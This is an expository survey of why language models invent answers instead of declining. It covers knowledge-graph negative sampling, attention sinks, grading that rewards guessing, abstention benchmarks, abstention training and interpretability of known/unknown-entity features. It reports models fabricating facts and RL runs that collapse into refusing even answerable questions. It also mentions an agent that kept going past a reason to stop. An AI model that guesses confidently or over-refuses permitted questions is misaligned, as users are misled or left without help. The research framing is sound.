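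The usual tests don't show what a network does when no answer exists. As *GLIDR* (2025) explains, researchers build the test questions from true facts held back from training, so every question has an answer. A program may also be set to keep ranking candidates even when a filter rules them all out. In one experiment in *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025), the program went back to ranking the unfiltered candidates when this happened.

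Training treats many true facts as false in this way. In 2015, Nickel and colleagues reported that Freebase, a large knowledge graph, lacked a birthplace for 71% of the people in it. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 patients are allergic to penicillin, but only 80 of them have the allergy on record, so 20 of the other 920 patients are also allergic. If training draws 256 substitutes from those 920 for each recorded allergy, about 5.6 of the substitutes (256 × 20/920) produce true facts that training treats as false.

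Moon estimates this risk from the recorded facts alone:

risk = ((1 − ε) / ε) × d / (N − d)

In this formula, d is the number of recorded answers, N is the number of possible answers and ε is the share of true facts that the graph contains. With 80 recorded answers, 1,000 patients and a share of 0.8, the risk is again 20/920, or 2.2%. The risk grows with the number of recorded answers, so Moon's method draws fewer negative samples when there are many such answers. Under one of its settings, each of the 80 penicillin allergies would get three substitutes instead of 256. The formula assumes that every true fact is equally likely to be recorded, which is doubtful for a graph that covers famous people better than obscure ones.

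Moon reports over 90% fewer true facts among the negative samples, counting only facts held back for testing. The method also changes how much each negative sample counts. On an extract of Freebase, DistMult ranked the right entity in the top ten for 54.0% of the test questions, up from 48.4% with a standard method. For another model, RotatE, the figure rose only from 53.1% to 53.9%. The standard method could draw the held-back facts as negative samples, yet the models trained with it still ranked the right entity in the top ten about half the time. The patterns that similar entities share can outweigh the occasional training step that treats a true fact as false.

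A developer could set a cut-off and treat every triple below it as false, but the score would still not distinguish a false statement from an unrecorded fact, because training gave both the same target. To address this, Sousa trains a second model on explicit negative statements and uses each model to choose the other's negative samples. This improved predictions, although the Wikidata negatives came from peer comparison, which sometimes labels true facts as false. Training builds the closed-world assumption into an embedding model's vectors, so adding a missing entry to the graph does not change the model's scores until the model is retrained.

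### Attention with nothing to attend to

Language models also use softmax internally, before the step that selects a word. At each token, components called attention heads combine information from that token and the ones before it. A head computes a relevance score aⱼ for each of these tokens, softmax turns the scores into weights wⱼ, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ. The model adds this output to its running representation of the current token. Because the weights must sum to one, a head distributes its full weight across these tokens even when none of them contains the feature it responds to.

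Models often solve this by putting the weight on an uninformative token, usually the first, whose value vector is close to zero. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. If three words score −8, −9 and −10 and the first token scores 0, the first token gets a weight of 0.9995, as the "none" option did, and the head adds almost nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start of the text.

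Ran-Milo proved that softmax attention needs a sink to perform some tasks. In one, a head must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. A one-layer model that does this accurately enough must put nearly all its attention weight on the first token at every position except the trigger. Otherwise some weight would fall on ordinary tokens, and the output could stay at zero only if their value vectors were close to zero, which would leave the head with nothing to average at the trigger. Attention whose weights don't have to sum to one can perform the same task without a sink.

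Some newer models give each head a built-in "none" option instead. The formula in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which follows OpenAI's gpt-oss models, amounts to

wⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(s) + Σₖ exp(aₖ))

where s is a number that each head learns in training. An earlier proposal by Miller in 2023, which *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) describes, simply added 1 to the denominator, the same as setting s to 0. The share that goes to exp(s) carries no value vector, so it adds nothing to the output. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as computing ordinary softmax weights and multiplying them all by one factor between 0 and 1. With s at 0, the factor is 0.92 for scores of 2, 1 and 0, and 0.0005 for −8, −9 and −10.

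Heavy attention to one token doesn't always mean that a head has found nothing. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in image models. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the normal length and switched a head off. Others had vectors of normal length and spread shared information across the image. Adding a gate that lets heads switch off without a sink removed the detectable sinks of the first kind but increased those of the second. To learn what a sink does, a researcher has to examine its value vector as well as its attention weight.

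If Mary's notes never mention penicillin, an attention head that detects mentions of the drug adds almost nothing to the representation. The same happens when the text is about the weather, so the head's inactivity doesn't indicate that a search found nothing. Its output resembles an empty database result without a statement that the database is complete, which would be needed to interpret the result as "no".

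## Why training rewards a guess, and how models learn to decline

Whether a language model writes "I don't know" or invents an answer depends on its training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. In post-training, developers use examples and rewards to turn the resulting base model into an assistant. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that both stages encourage hallucinations, meaning plausible false statements, for different reasons. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

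### Birthdays that appear once

The argument about pretraining starts from a link between writing statements and judging them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. Any base model can serve as a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Now test this judge on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training text and half random picks from E. If the judge is wrong about a share e of the mixture, then

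model's error rate ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between how often the model writes statements that the judge accepts and how often the training text contains them.

The proof splits 2e into the share of E that the judge accepts and the share of true text that it rejects. The model gives every accepted falsehood a probability above 1/|E|, so if the judge accepts a tenth of E, the model writes those falsehoods at least a tenth of the time. The model also writes rejected statements as often as they occur in the true text, to within δ. Valid rejected statements make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the other rejected statements it writes are false.

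A model that never learned a person's birthday but always gives a date spreads its probability evenly, at 1/365 per date. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The judge is therefore wrong about the true half of the mixture and right about the rest, so e is 1/2. With δ at 0, the formula puts the model's error rate at 1 − 1/364 or more, and the actual rate is 364/365.

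The model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know", but pretraining rewards it for matching its training text. Obituaries give dates of birth and seldom mention that the writer doesn't know one, so a model that always declined would make no errors but would predict obituaries badly.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024, first version 2023), Kalai and Vempala had already used the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text to estimate how common such errors must be. The same kind of quantity helps to estimate how many members a Wikidata class lacks. If 200 of 1,000 birthday statements concern people who appear only once, roughly 20% of further statements would concern people the text never covered. A base model that imitates the text will write about such people just as often, and it can only guess their birthdays.

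Kalai and Vempala considered models that write without a prompt. The 2025 paper added questions and "I don't know" replies. For birthdays, its bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them whose question gets an answer, rather than an abstention, exactly once in the training data. If s is 0.2 and δ is 0, the bound is about 19% for a billion examples and 8% for a million.

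The theorem assumes that facts are arbitrary, so that knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. It also assumes that the training text has no errors, though errors in real text would only lead the model to make more of them. The most important condition is a small δ. Pretraining tends to produce this, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

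Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that has a table of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. This is consistent with the theorem because the program's δ is large. The theorem also doesn't explain errors about Einstein's birthday, which the training text repeats, or errors in arithmetic, which follows rules. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about invented references, because most real publications appear in several places. For a yes/no question like the one about Mary, |E| is 1 and the first formula gives no useful bound, so the 2025 paper covers multiple-choice questions with a separate theorem.

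### Grading that pays for a guess

Post-training could teach a model to decline, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Someone who guesses 365 unknown birthdays can expect to score one point, with no penalty for the 364 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score below a fair reply that contains a hallucination. Developers who choose the version of a model with the best scores will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

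The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering beats declining when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The paper mistakenly gives it as 2.

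| Confidence | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Better reply under the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | the answer |

Penalties for errors are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues want test makers to state the penalty and add it to the main benchmarks. The *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), keeps the argument about incentives and calls tests with a stated penalty "open rubric" evaluations.

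Tests for hallucination already exist, but OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a few such tests won't help while the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses. Search engines will supply many missing facts, but when a search finds nothing, right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess. The paper accepts that any particular t is arbitrary, but argues that a stated target lets one model do well at every t, whereas a hidden one forces developers to choose a single level of caution.

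A harder objection is that some errors do more harm than others. A false "no" about Mary's allergy is more dangerous than a false "yes". A hospital could deduct 99 points for a false "no" and far fewer for a false "yes". Answering "no" would then score better on average than declining only when the model's confidence is above 0.99. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores such differences and consider penalties based on real harm impractical for general tests.

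### How often models decline

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. The reasons for declining include unknown answers, false premises, outdated knowledge, subjective questions and missing details. In one example of missing details, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. A second language model marks whether each reply abstains, and its marks were 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained.

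Results from Kirichenko and colleagues support the argument about incentives. They tested successive versions of Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training, and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, even on mathematics. The reasoning-trained models often expressed doubt in their reasoning before giving a definite final answer. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (weights) made almost no difference to abstention.

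More recent scores are better but uneven. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists three commercial models' scores on unanswerable maths problems in *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* (2026). It has similar pages for questions nobody can answer, false premises and outdated knowledge.

| Recall, May 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 95.7% | 100% | 82.6% |
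| Unanswerable maths problem | 67.9% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| False premise | 59.3% | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| Outdated knowledge | 35.7% | 73.2% | 19.6% |

The percentages look like fractions of a few dozen questions each, so small differences mean little, and newer models have replaced all three. The gap between rows is more informative. These models nearly always declined when nobody knew the answer, but accepted a third or more of the false premises.

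A model can decline often without recognising when it should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions, then replaced the right option with a wrong one. With the right option present, the models declined between 0% (ChatGPT 5.6 Terra) and 63% (ChatGPT Astra) of the questions. Removing it raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average, so most of the difference between models came from how cautious they were in general. The largest rises, about 11 points, were for ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and for the other six models the change could be due to chance.

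Agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, have a related weakness. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes tasks that an agent should stop partway. On these, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped correctly in 79.4% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 67.7%. GPT-5.5 found the reason to stop but carried on in another 28.1% of its runs.

### Training models to decline

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that using the confidence-target rule as the reward, to discourage guessing, can produce a model that declines everything.

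If a model answers with probability a, each training step changes the score behind that probability by an amount proportional to a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when a is 0.001. If the model starts by answering nearly everything and its average reward is negative, training lowers a for all questions, including those it can answer, because it handles them with much of the same machinery. Eventually a is so small that training can barely raise it again, even for questions the model should answer. Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but the usual form of that term shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero to zero, which looks like progress. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the model stopped answering questions it could still solve within the first ten training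 steps.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, met the same collapse with rewards of 1 for success, c for declining and 0 for an error. This is the confidence-target rule in different units. Adding 3 to the scores 1, 0 and −3 and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.75 and 0, so c plays the part of t. Their method, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

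The logarithm of P(success) falls without limit as success becomes rare, so there is always a strong push away from declining everything.

Arora and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems, with instructions ranging from "be very optimistic" to "be quite careful". On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most careful setting cut the larger model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. Those figures imply that the model declined at least 73% of the problems and that at most two thirds of its answers were right. With c at 0.8, the confidence-target rule would require more than 80% to be right.

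The new objective is more lenient than the rule it replaces, because an objective as strict as the rule would collapse. If the model has a probability p below c of getting a question right, the objective is highest when the model answers (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time. With c at 0.75 and p at 0.6, it should answer 62.5% of the time, whereas under the old rule it should never answer.

GracefulRL still gave more correct answers at lower error rates than a baseline that trained the model to state its confidence and applied a threshold afterwards. The training also carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model's F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8, compared with 0.590 for Qwen's own assistant model of the same size.

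Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, needed just one problem. It asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, and omits the earlier rate. Models often notice such a gap in their reasoning, then invent a rate. Li and Gu used two copies of a model. The "teacher" sees the problem with an instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain, while the "student" sees only the problem. As the student writes, training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. After ten updates, Qwen3-4B had changed as follows on 744 test questions:

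| Version of Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable: abstained | Answerable: right | Answerable: wrongly abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Original, with the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Trained on 1,120 problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

Training on the same problem with the missing rate restored left abstention at 45.8%, so the effect depended on the rate being missing. One example could hardly have taught the model to detect missing information, so the training more likely made it act on what it could already detect.

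### Controlling abstention from outside

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and accept only the answers that pass a confidence threshold. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with abstention training at the same coverage, which is the share of questions answered. Otherwise a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy looks more reliable than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, although the second might be just as accurate on its most confident 5%.

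TAPS trains a model only to answer correctly, then uses a small classifier to estimate from the model's internal signals whether each answer is right. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, 26.0% of TAPS's answers were wrong, compared with 27.4% for TruthRL, which trains models to abstain, when both methods answered the same share of questions. TAPS did better than TruthRL on one model, a reasoning model, and slightly worse on the other two. It beat two other training methods by 8 and 9 points.

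TruthRL's abstention rate was also hard to adjust. The method scores right answers 1 and wrong ones −1, so raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 should move the break-even confidence from 0.25 to 0.75. Retraining with these rewards changed coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL mainly improved the answers themselves. The original model would have been wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined. Using a good confidence estimate to decide when the original model should abstain did as well, at 84.6%.

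A separate selector may not work on questions from outside its training dataset. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained one for Qwen3-14B on questions from a trivia dataset. On new questions from that dataset, the selector answered 30.9%, compared with 20.2% for a simpler confidence filter, and its error rate among answers was 14.5%, compared with 23.0%. On questions from another dataset, it scored worse than always abstaining. Their reinforcement learning showed no reliable gain, but they used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence against the approach.

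### One label for different replies

All these methods treat abstention as a single outcome. AbstentionBench counts a reply as abstaining if it expresses ignorance, adds caveats or points out what makes the question unanswerable. "I don't know", "nobody knows" and "there is none" can therefore all get the same mark. Suppose the doctor asks when Mary's penicillin reaction happened:

| Reply | If she reacted but nobody recorded the date | If she never reacted |
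|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | honest | honest, but leaves the premise standing |
| "Nobody recorded the date." | true | misleading |
| "She never had a reaction." | false and dangerous | true |

A reward that classes all three replies as abstentions gives them the same score in both columns. Their expected scores are then equal whatever probability the model assigns to each column, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer the true reply to the dangerous one. Raising the reward for abstaining raises all three scores equally. Training will then tend to reinforce whichever wording the model already uses most.

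Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, come close to separating the cases. Their program halts a model's reasoning when phrases expressing uncertainty become unusually frequent, and it can limit false alarms on answerable questions to a chosen rate, such as 5%. They sorted 102 phrases by whether they express impossibility, speculation or insufficient information, but the stopping rule counts them together, and they suggest that the model then reply only "I don't know".

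"There is none" is an answer and should be graded as one. A student asked for a real number whose square is −1 deserves full marks for writing "no such number", but not for writing "I can't tell". The confidence-target rule can handle this without any change to its arithmetic. If t is 0.75, a model that is 90% confident that Mary never had a reaction should give that answer, for an expected score of 0.6 points. If it is only 60% confident, it should answer "I don't know". "Nobody recorded the date" should also earn a point or a penalty, because it is a claim that notes in a previous doctor's files could disprove.

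Grading these replies requires an answer key that distinguishes them. AbstentionBench already groups its datasets by the reason for abstaining, so a judge could check whether a reply to a false-premise question rejects the right premise. For patients like Mary, the key has to come from someone who knows that no reaction took place. If a developer instead entered "none" wherever a record was blank, training would reward over-closure.

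## What happens inside a language model that lacks the answer

Li and Gu's payphone experiment suggested that a model can detect missing information and still fail to act on it. Anyone who has a model's weights can look for this detection by recording every number the model computes as it answers. Researchers have found signals that separate names a model recognises from names it doesn't, and others that push it towards answering or declining. It is less clear how much the model relies on these signals, and whether any of them represents that something does not exist.

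### Reading and changing activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular text. They include a vector of thousands of numbers that represents the current token. The network updates this vector as it computes, and the final version determines the scores for possible next tokens.

A direction is another vector with the same number of entries as the representation. To measure how strongly a representation points along it, a researcher multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. With two entries instead of thousands, the representation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If the result is high for unknown people and low for famous ones, the direction carries information about the difference.

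Researchers can find such a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier, on labelled examples. They can also train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns thousands of directions without labels and approximates any activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers call each of these directions a feature and interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it.

A direction can carry information that the model never uses, so researchers also intervene. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the representation and let the model continue. Adding 5 × (0.6, 0.8) to the example gives (6, 5) and raises the reading to 7.6. Researchers can also remove a direction or copy its value from one prompt to another.

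AUROC is a common measure of how well a signal separates two groups. It is the probability that the signal scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models to complete sentences about their attributes, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest. Every "unknown" entity was therefore in Wikidata but unknown to the model.

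They then read the features at the last token of each name. For each feature, they calculated

separation = share of unknown entities that activate it − share of known entities that activate it

and the reverse for features of known entities. A feature active on 80% of unknown players and 10% of known ones would score 0.7 for players. To find features that worked for every type of entity, they ranked each one by its lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, and excluded any that often fired on random text. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top "unknown" feature fired on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while the top "known" feature fired on the real versions.

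They also put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The unmodified model declined some of them. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all of them, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced them slightly and led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The autoencoder had learned its features from the base model, so post-training seems to have connected refusals to a distinction the base model already made.

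The replies also varied with steering strength. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unmodified model answered "Berlin, Germany". With moderate steering, it said it had no access to real-time information. With twice as much steering, it said it could find no information about a player of that name, although it hadn't searched for any.

The "unknown" feature works partly through attention. Some attention heads normally copy facts about a name, such as a player's team, to the place where the model writes its answer. Strengthening the feature made those heads attend less to the name. Ferrando and colleagues found similar patterns in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but with weaker effects on refusals. In Llama, strengthening the "known" feature didn't reduce refusals at all.

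### Declining by default

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. They traced which features activated or suppressed others as the model prepared the first word of its answer. When they asked what sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a definitive record of such a sports figure. When they gave it the same name in plain text to complete, without the chat format, it wrote "Pickleball".

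The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default whenever the text is formatted as a conversation between a user and the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for the player activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". To test this mechanism, the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, and the model named a seemingly random sport. Suppressing those features during the Jordan question sometimes produced uncertain replies such as "Underspecified".

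This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model eventually declined to answer. Without any intervention, it declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, through much the same mechanism as for Batkin.

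The researchers warned that they had captured only part of the mechanism. Activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. The "can't answer" features are also active both when the assistant lacks information and when it disputes the premise of a question. A doctor would want to separate these cases, but the features' activity alone wouldn't show whether Mary's reaction is undated or never happened.

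### Strong steering and ordinary use

Because steering requires strong interventions, it may force the model to do something it wouldn't normally do. In Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, the added vector was about twice as long as the representation it changed. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, repeated the main steering result on 400 new questions, where strengthening the "unknown" feature raised abstention from 33% to 79%. When they then set the feature at the last token of the name to a value near the top of its natural range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Setting it to the unnaturally high value that steering produces raised abstention by 12 points.

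In another test, Che and Li paired questions about known and unknown entities. Abstention was 27.7 points higher for the unknown ones. Copying the feature's value from each unknown entity to its known partner reproduced only 12% of that gap, and the true effect could have been zero. Varying a different direction, which controls whether the model refuses harmful requests, within its natural range changed refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect a real effect.

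The "known" feature also had little effect. Some things have both a common name and a rare one, such as the game *Battlefield Play4Free*, also called BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, the model's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when the question used the common name. Copying the whole representation at the last token of the common name into the question with the rare name recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the "known" feature recovered none of it.

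Despite these results, the models may still distinguish known from unknown names internally. Che and Li also tested a broader direction, the average difference between the representations of the two groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value reproduced 89% of the gap in abstention, but removing it eliminated only 7%. The direction was almost enough to cause abstention, yet the model could abstain nearly as often without it, perhaps because other components carry the same information. In Gemma, copying reproduced 27% of the gap and removal eliminated 61%. The original features are therefore better evidence of what the model can distinguish than of how it decides to abstain.

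*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an even larger gap between detection and behaviour. One direction perfectly separated fake entities from real ones from layer 5 onwards, but steering along it made fabrication worse because a mechanism that copies the name into the answer dominated. In a separate test, turning the direction 15 degrees towards the one that controls refusal raised refusals from 13% to 60%.

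### When the model knows the name but not the fact

The Karpathy example suggests that an error about a familiar subject may look like a correct answer inside the model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues tested this with 12,293 factual questions in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). To see whether an answer depended on the model's associations with the subject, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They classified a wrong answer as "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. For example, a model that links Barack Obama with Chicago may write correctly that he taught there and wrongly that he was born there. A wrong birthplace for the obscure Brenda Johnston is more likely to be "unassociated", a guess that depends little on her name.

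On Llama 3 8B, detectors that use internal signals distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86–0.93. For associated errors, the AUROCs were only 0.48–0.69, and some detectors did no better than chance. After training to decline, the model declined 82% of the questions that had produced unassociated errors but only 33% of those that had produced associated ones.

Familiarity therefore provides little protection when people ask about well-known subjects. For the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, 94% of the answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated ones. For the most popular subjects, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated ones, so about three in ten errors were of the type that is hard to detect. A question about a famous person's drug allergies could lead to this type of error, because a model may know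 a lot about the person and about penicillin without knowing whether the person is allergic to it.

### Commitment and late correction

The work on names doesn't explain what happens when the name is familiar but the question has no known answer, or when a document omits the fact. In September 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and declining across several kinds of unanswerable question. They divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin a reply such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence" and all other tokens. Before the model writes anything, they calculate

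margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of a declining token

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. If "No" scores 14 and "Unknown" scores 11.5 for the question about Mary's allergy, the margin is 2.5. The margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer or decline in its full reply in 97.6% of cases.

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. One had questions that nobody can answer definitively, one was SQuAD 2.0, and one had questions that require several documents, with a necessary document removed from the unanswerable ones. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, so the models' internal states contained information about whether a question could be answered. On average, 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a positive margin,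 ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each feed-forward block, the other main component of a layer. Training adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open all the gates and, separately, to close them. A gate that stayed open despite pressure to close marked a component that promotes answering, and one that stayed closed despite pressure to open marked a component that promotes declining. Most gates followed the pressure, but a median of 5.2% of components resisted it, and they call these the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

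The margin is a sum of contributions from all the components, so it can be tracked through the layers. It usually grew in favour of answering until about 80% of the way through the model, even when the model eventually declined, and in those cases it then fell sharply. In the earlier example, the first layers might contribute +6 and the last ones −3.5, which leaves 2.5 in favour of an answer. The components that promote declining tend to act late, and their correction is often too small.

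This explanation fits the wrong answers, but the models also made the opposite error. They leaned towards declining on 32% of the answerable questions, so the correction was sometimes too strong. The components' names can also be misleading. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that promote answering, the models switched from declining to answering far more often than from answering to declining. These components had mainly been helping the models distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, which the models did less well without them.

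Part of the lost information is recoverable. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of the circuit's components instead of their total. It was correct about whether to answer 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margins. A similar classifier trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit reached 69.4%, about the same as the margins. A detector that uses a token's full activations reached 79.2%, so much of the gain doesn't depend on finding this particular circuit.

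Most of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary refusals, which fell from 32% to 12.7% of answerable questions. If half of the test questions were answerable, as the reported rates imply, the classifier still answered about 25% of the unanswerable ones, compared with about 30% for the margins. A hospital mainly worried about invented answers would gain less than the headline figure suggests.

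The margin also doesn't separate types of negative answer. "No" counts as an answering token, so a model that correctly replies "No, Mary never had a reaction" is counted as answering, just like one that invents a date. "Unanswerable" counts as declining whether nobody knows the fact or the supplied document omits it. The circuit helps explain when a model declines, but not what the model would need to know to say that something doesn't exist.

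### Unfamiliar and nonexistent

Existence and familiarity to a model can vary independently:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Michael Jordan | a song released after training |
| Not real | Harry Potter | "Turquoise Submarine" |

A feature for nonexistence would fire on the bottom row, and a feature for unfamiliarity on the right-hand column. Ferrando and colleagues selected their "unknown" feature using only Wikidata entities, so nothing in the selection favoured nonexistence. They also tested it on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

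| Model | "Unknown" feature fired | "Known" feature fired |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |

The "unknown" feature can't be a reliable sign of nonexistence, because it fired on songs that exist. If a user asked Gemma 2 2B about equal numbers of new and invented song titles, about 35% of the titles that activated the feature would be real (0.53/1.53), even if it fired on every invented one. The feature is also an incomplete measure of unfamiliarity. Neither feature fired in Gemma 2 2B for at least 41% of the new songs, perhaps because some titles consist of ordinary phrases or match older songs.

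Ferrando and colleagues tested the simpler explanation that the feature responds to improbable words, and found almost no correlation between its activity and how predictable a token was in ordinary web text. Tokens that activated the feature were somewhat less predictable than average, but it fired on only about 0.5% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B, far too few for a general detector of surprising words.

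The left-hand column of the first table supports the same reading. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) finds features with Ferrando and colleagues' method, using Harry Potter as an example of a known entity and an invented name, Jaime Vasquez, as an example of an unknown one. Harry Potter can count as known, though he is fictional, because the model's training data contains so much about him.

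*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested four Polish language models on famous, obscure and invented athletes, with 42 names in each group, and measured how concentrated the activations were just before each answer, without training a classifier. This measure separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with AUROCs of 0.97–1.00, but obscure athletes from invented ones with AUROCs of only 0.70–0.82. It mostly grouped the obscure athletes with the invented ones, whereas a detector of existence should have grouped them with the famous ones.

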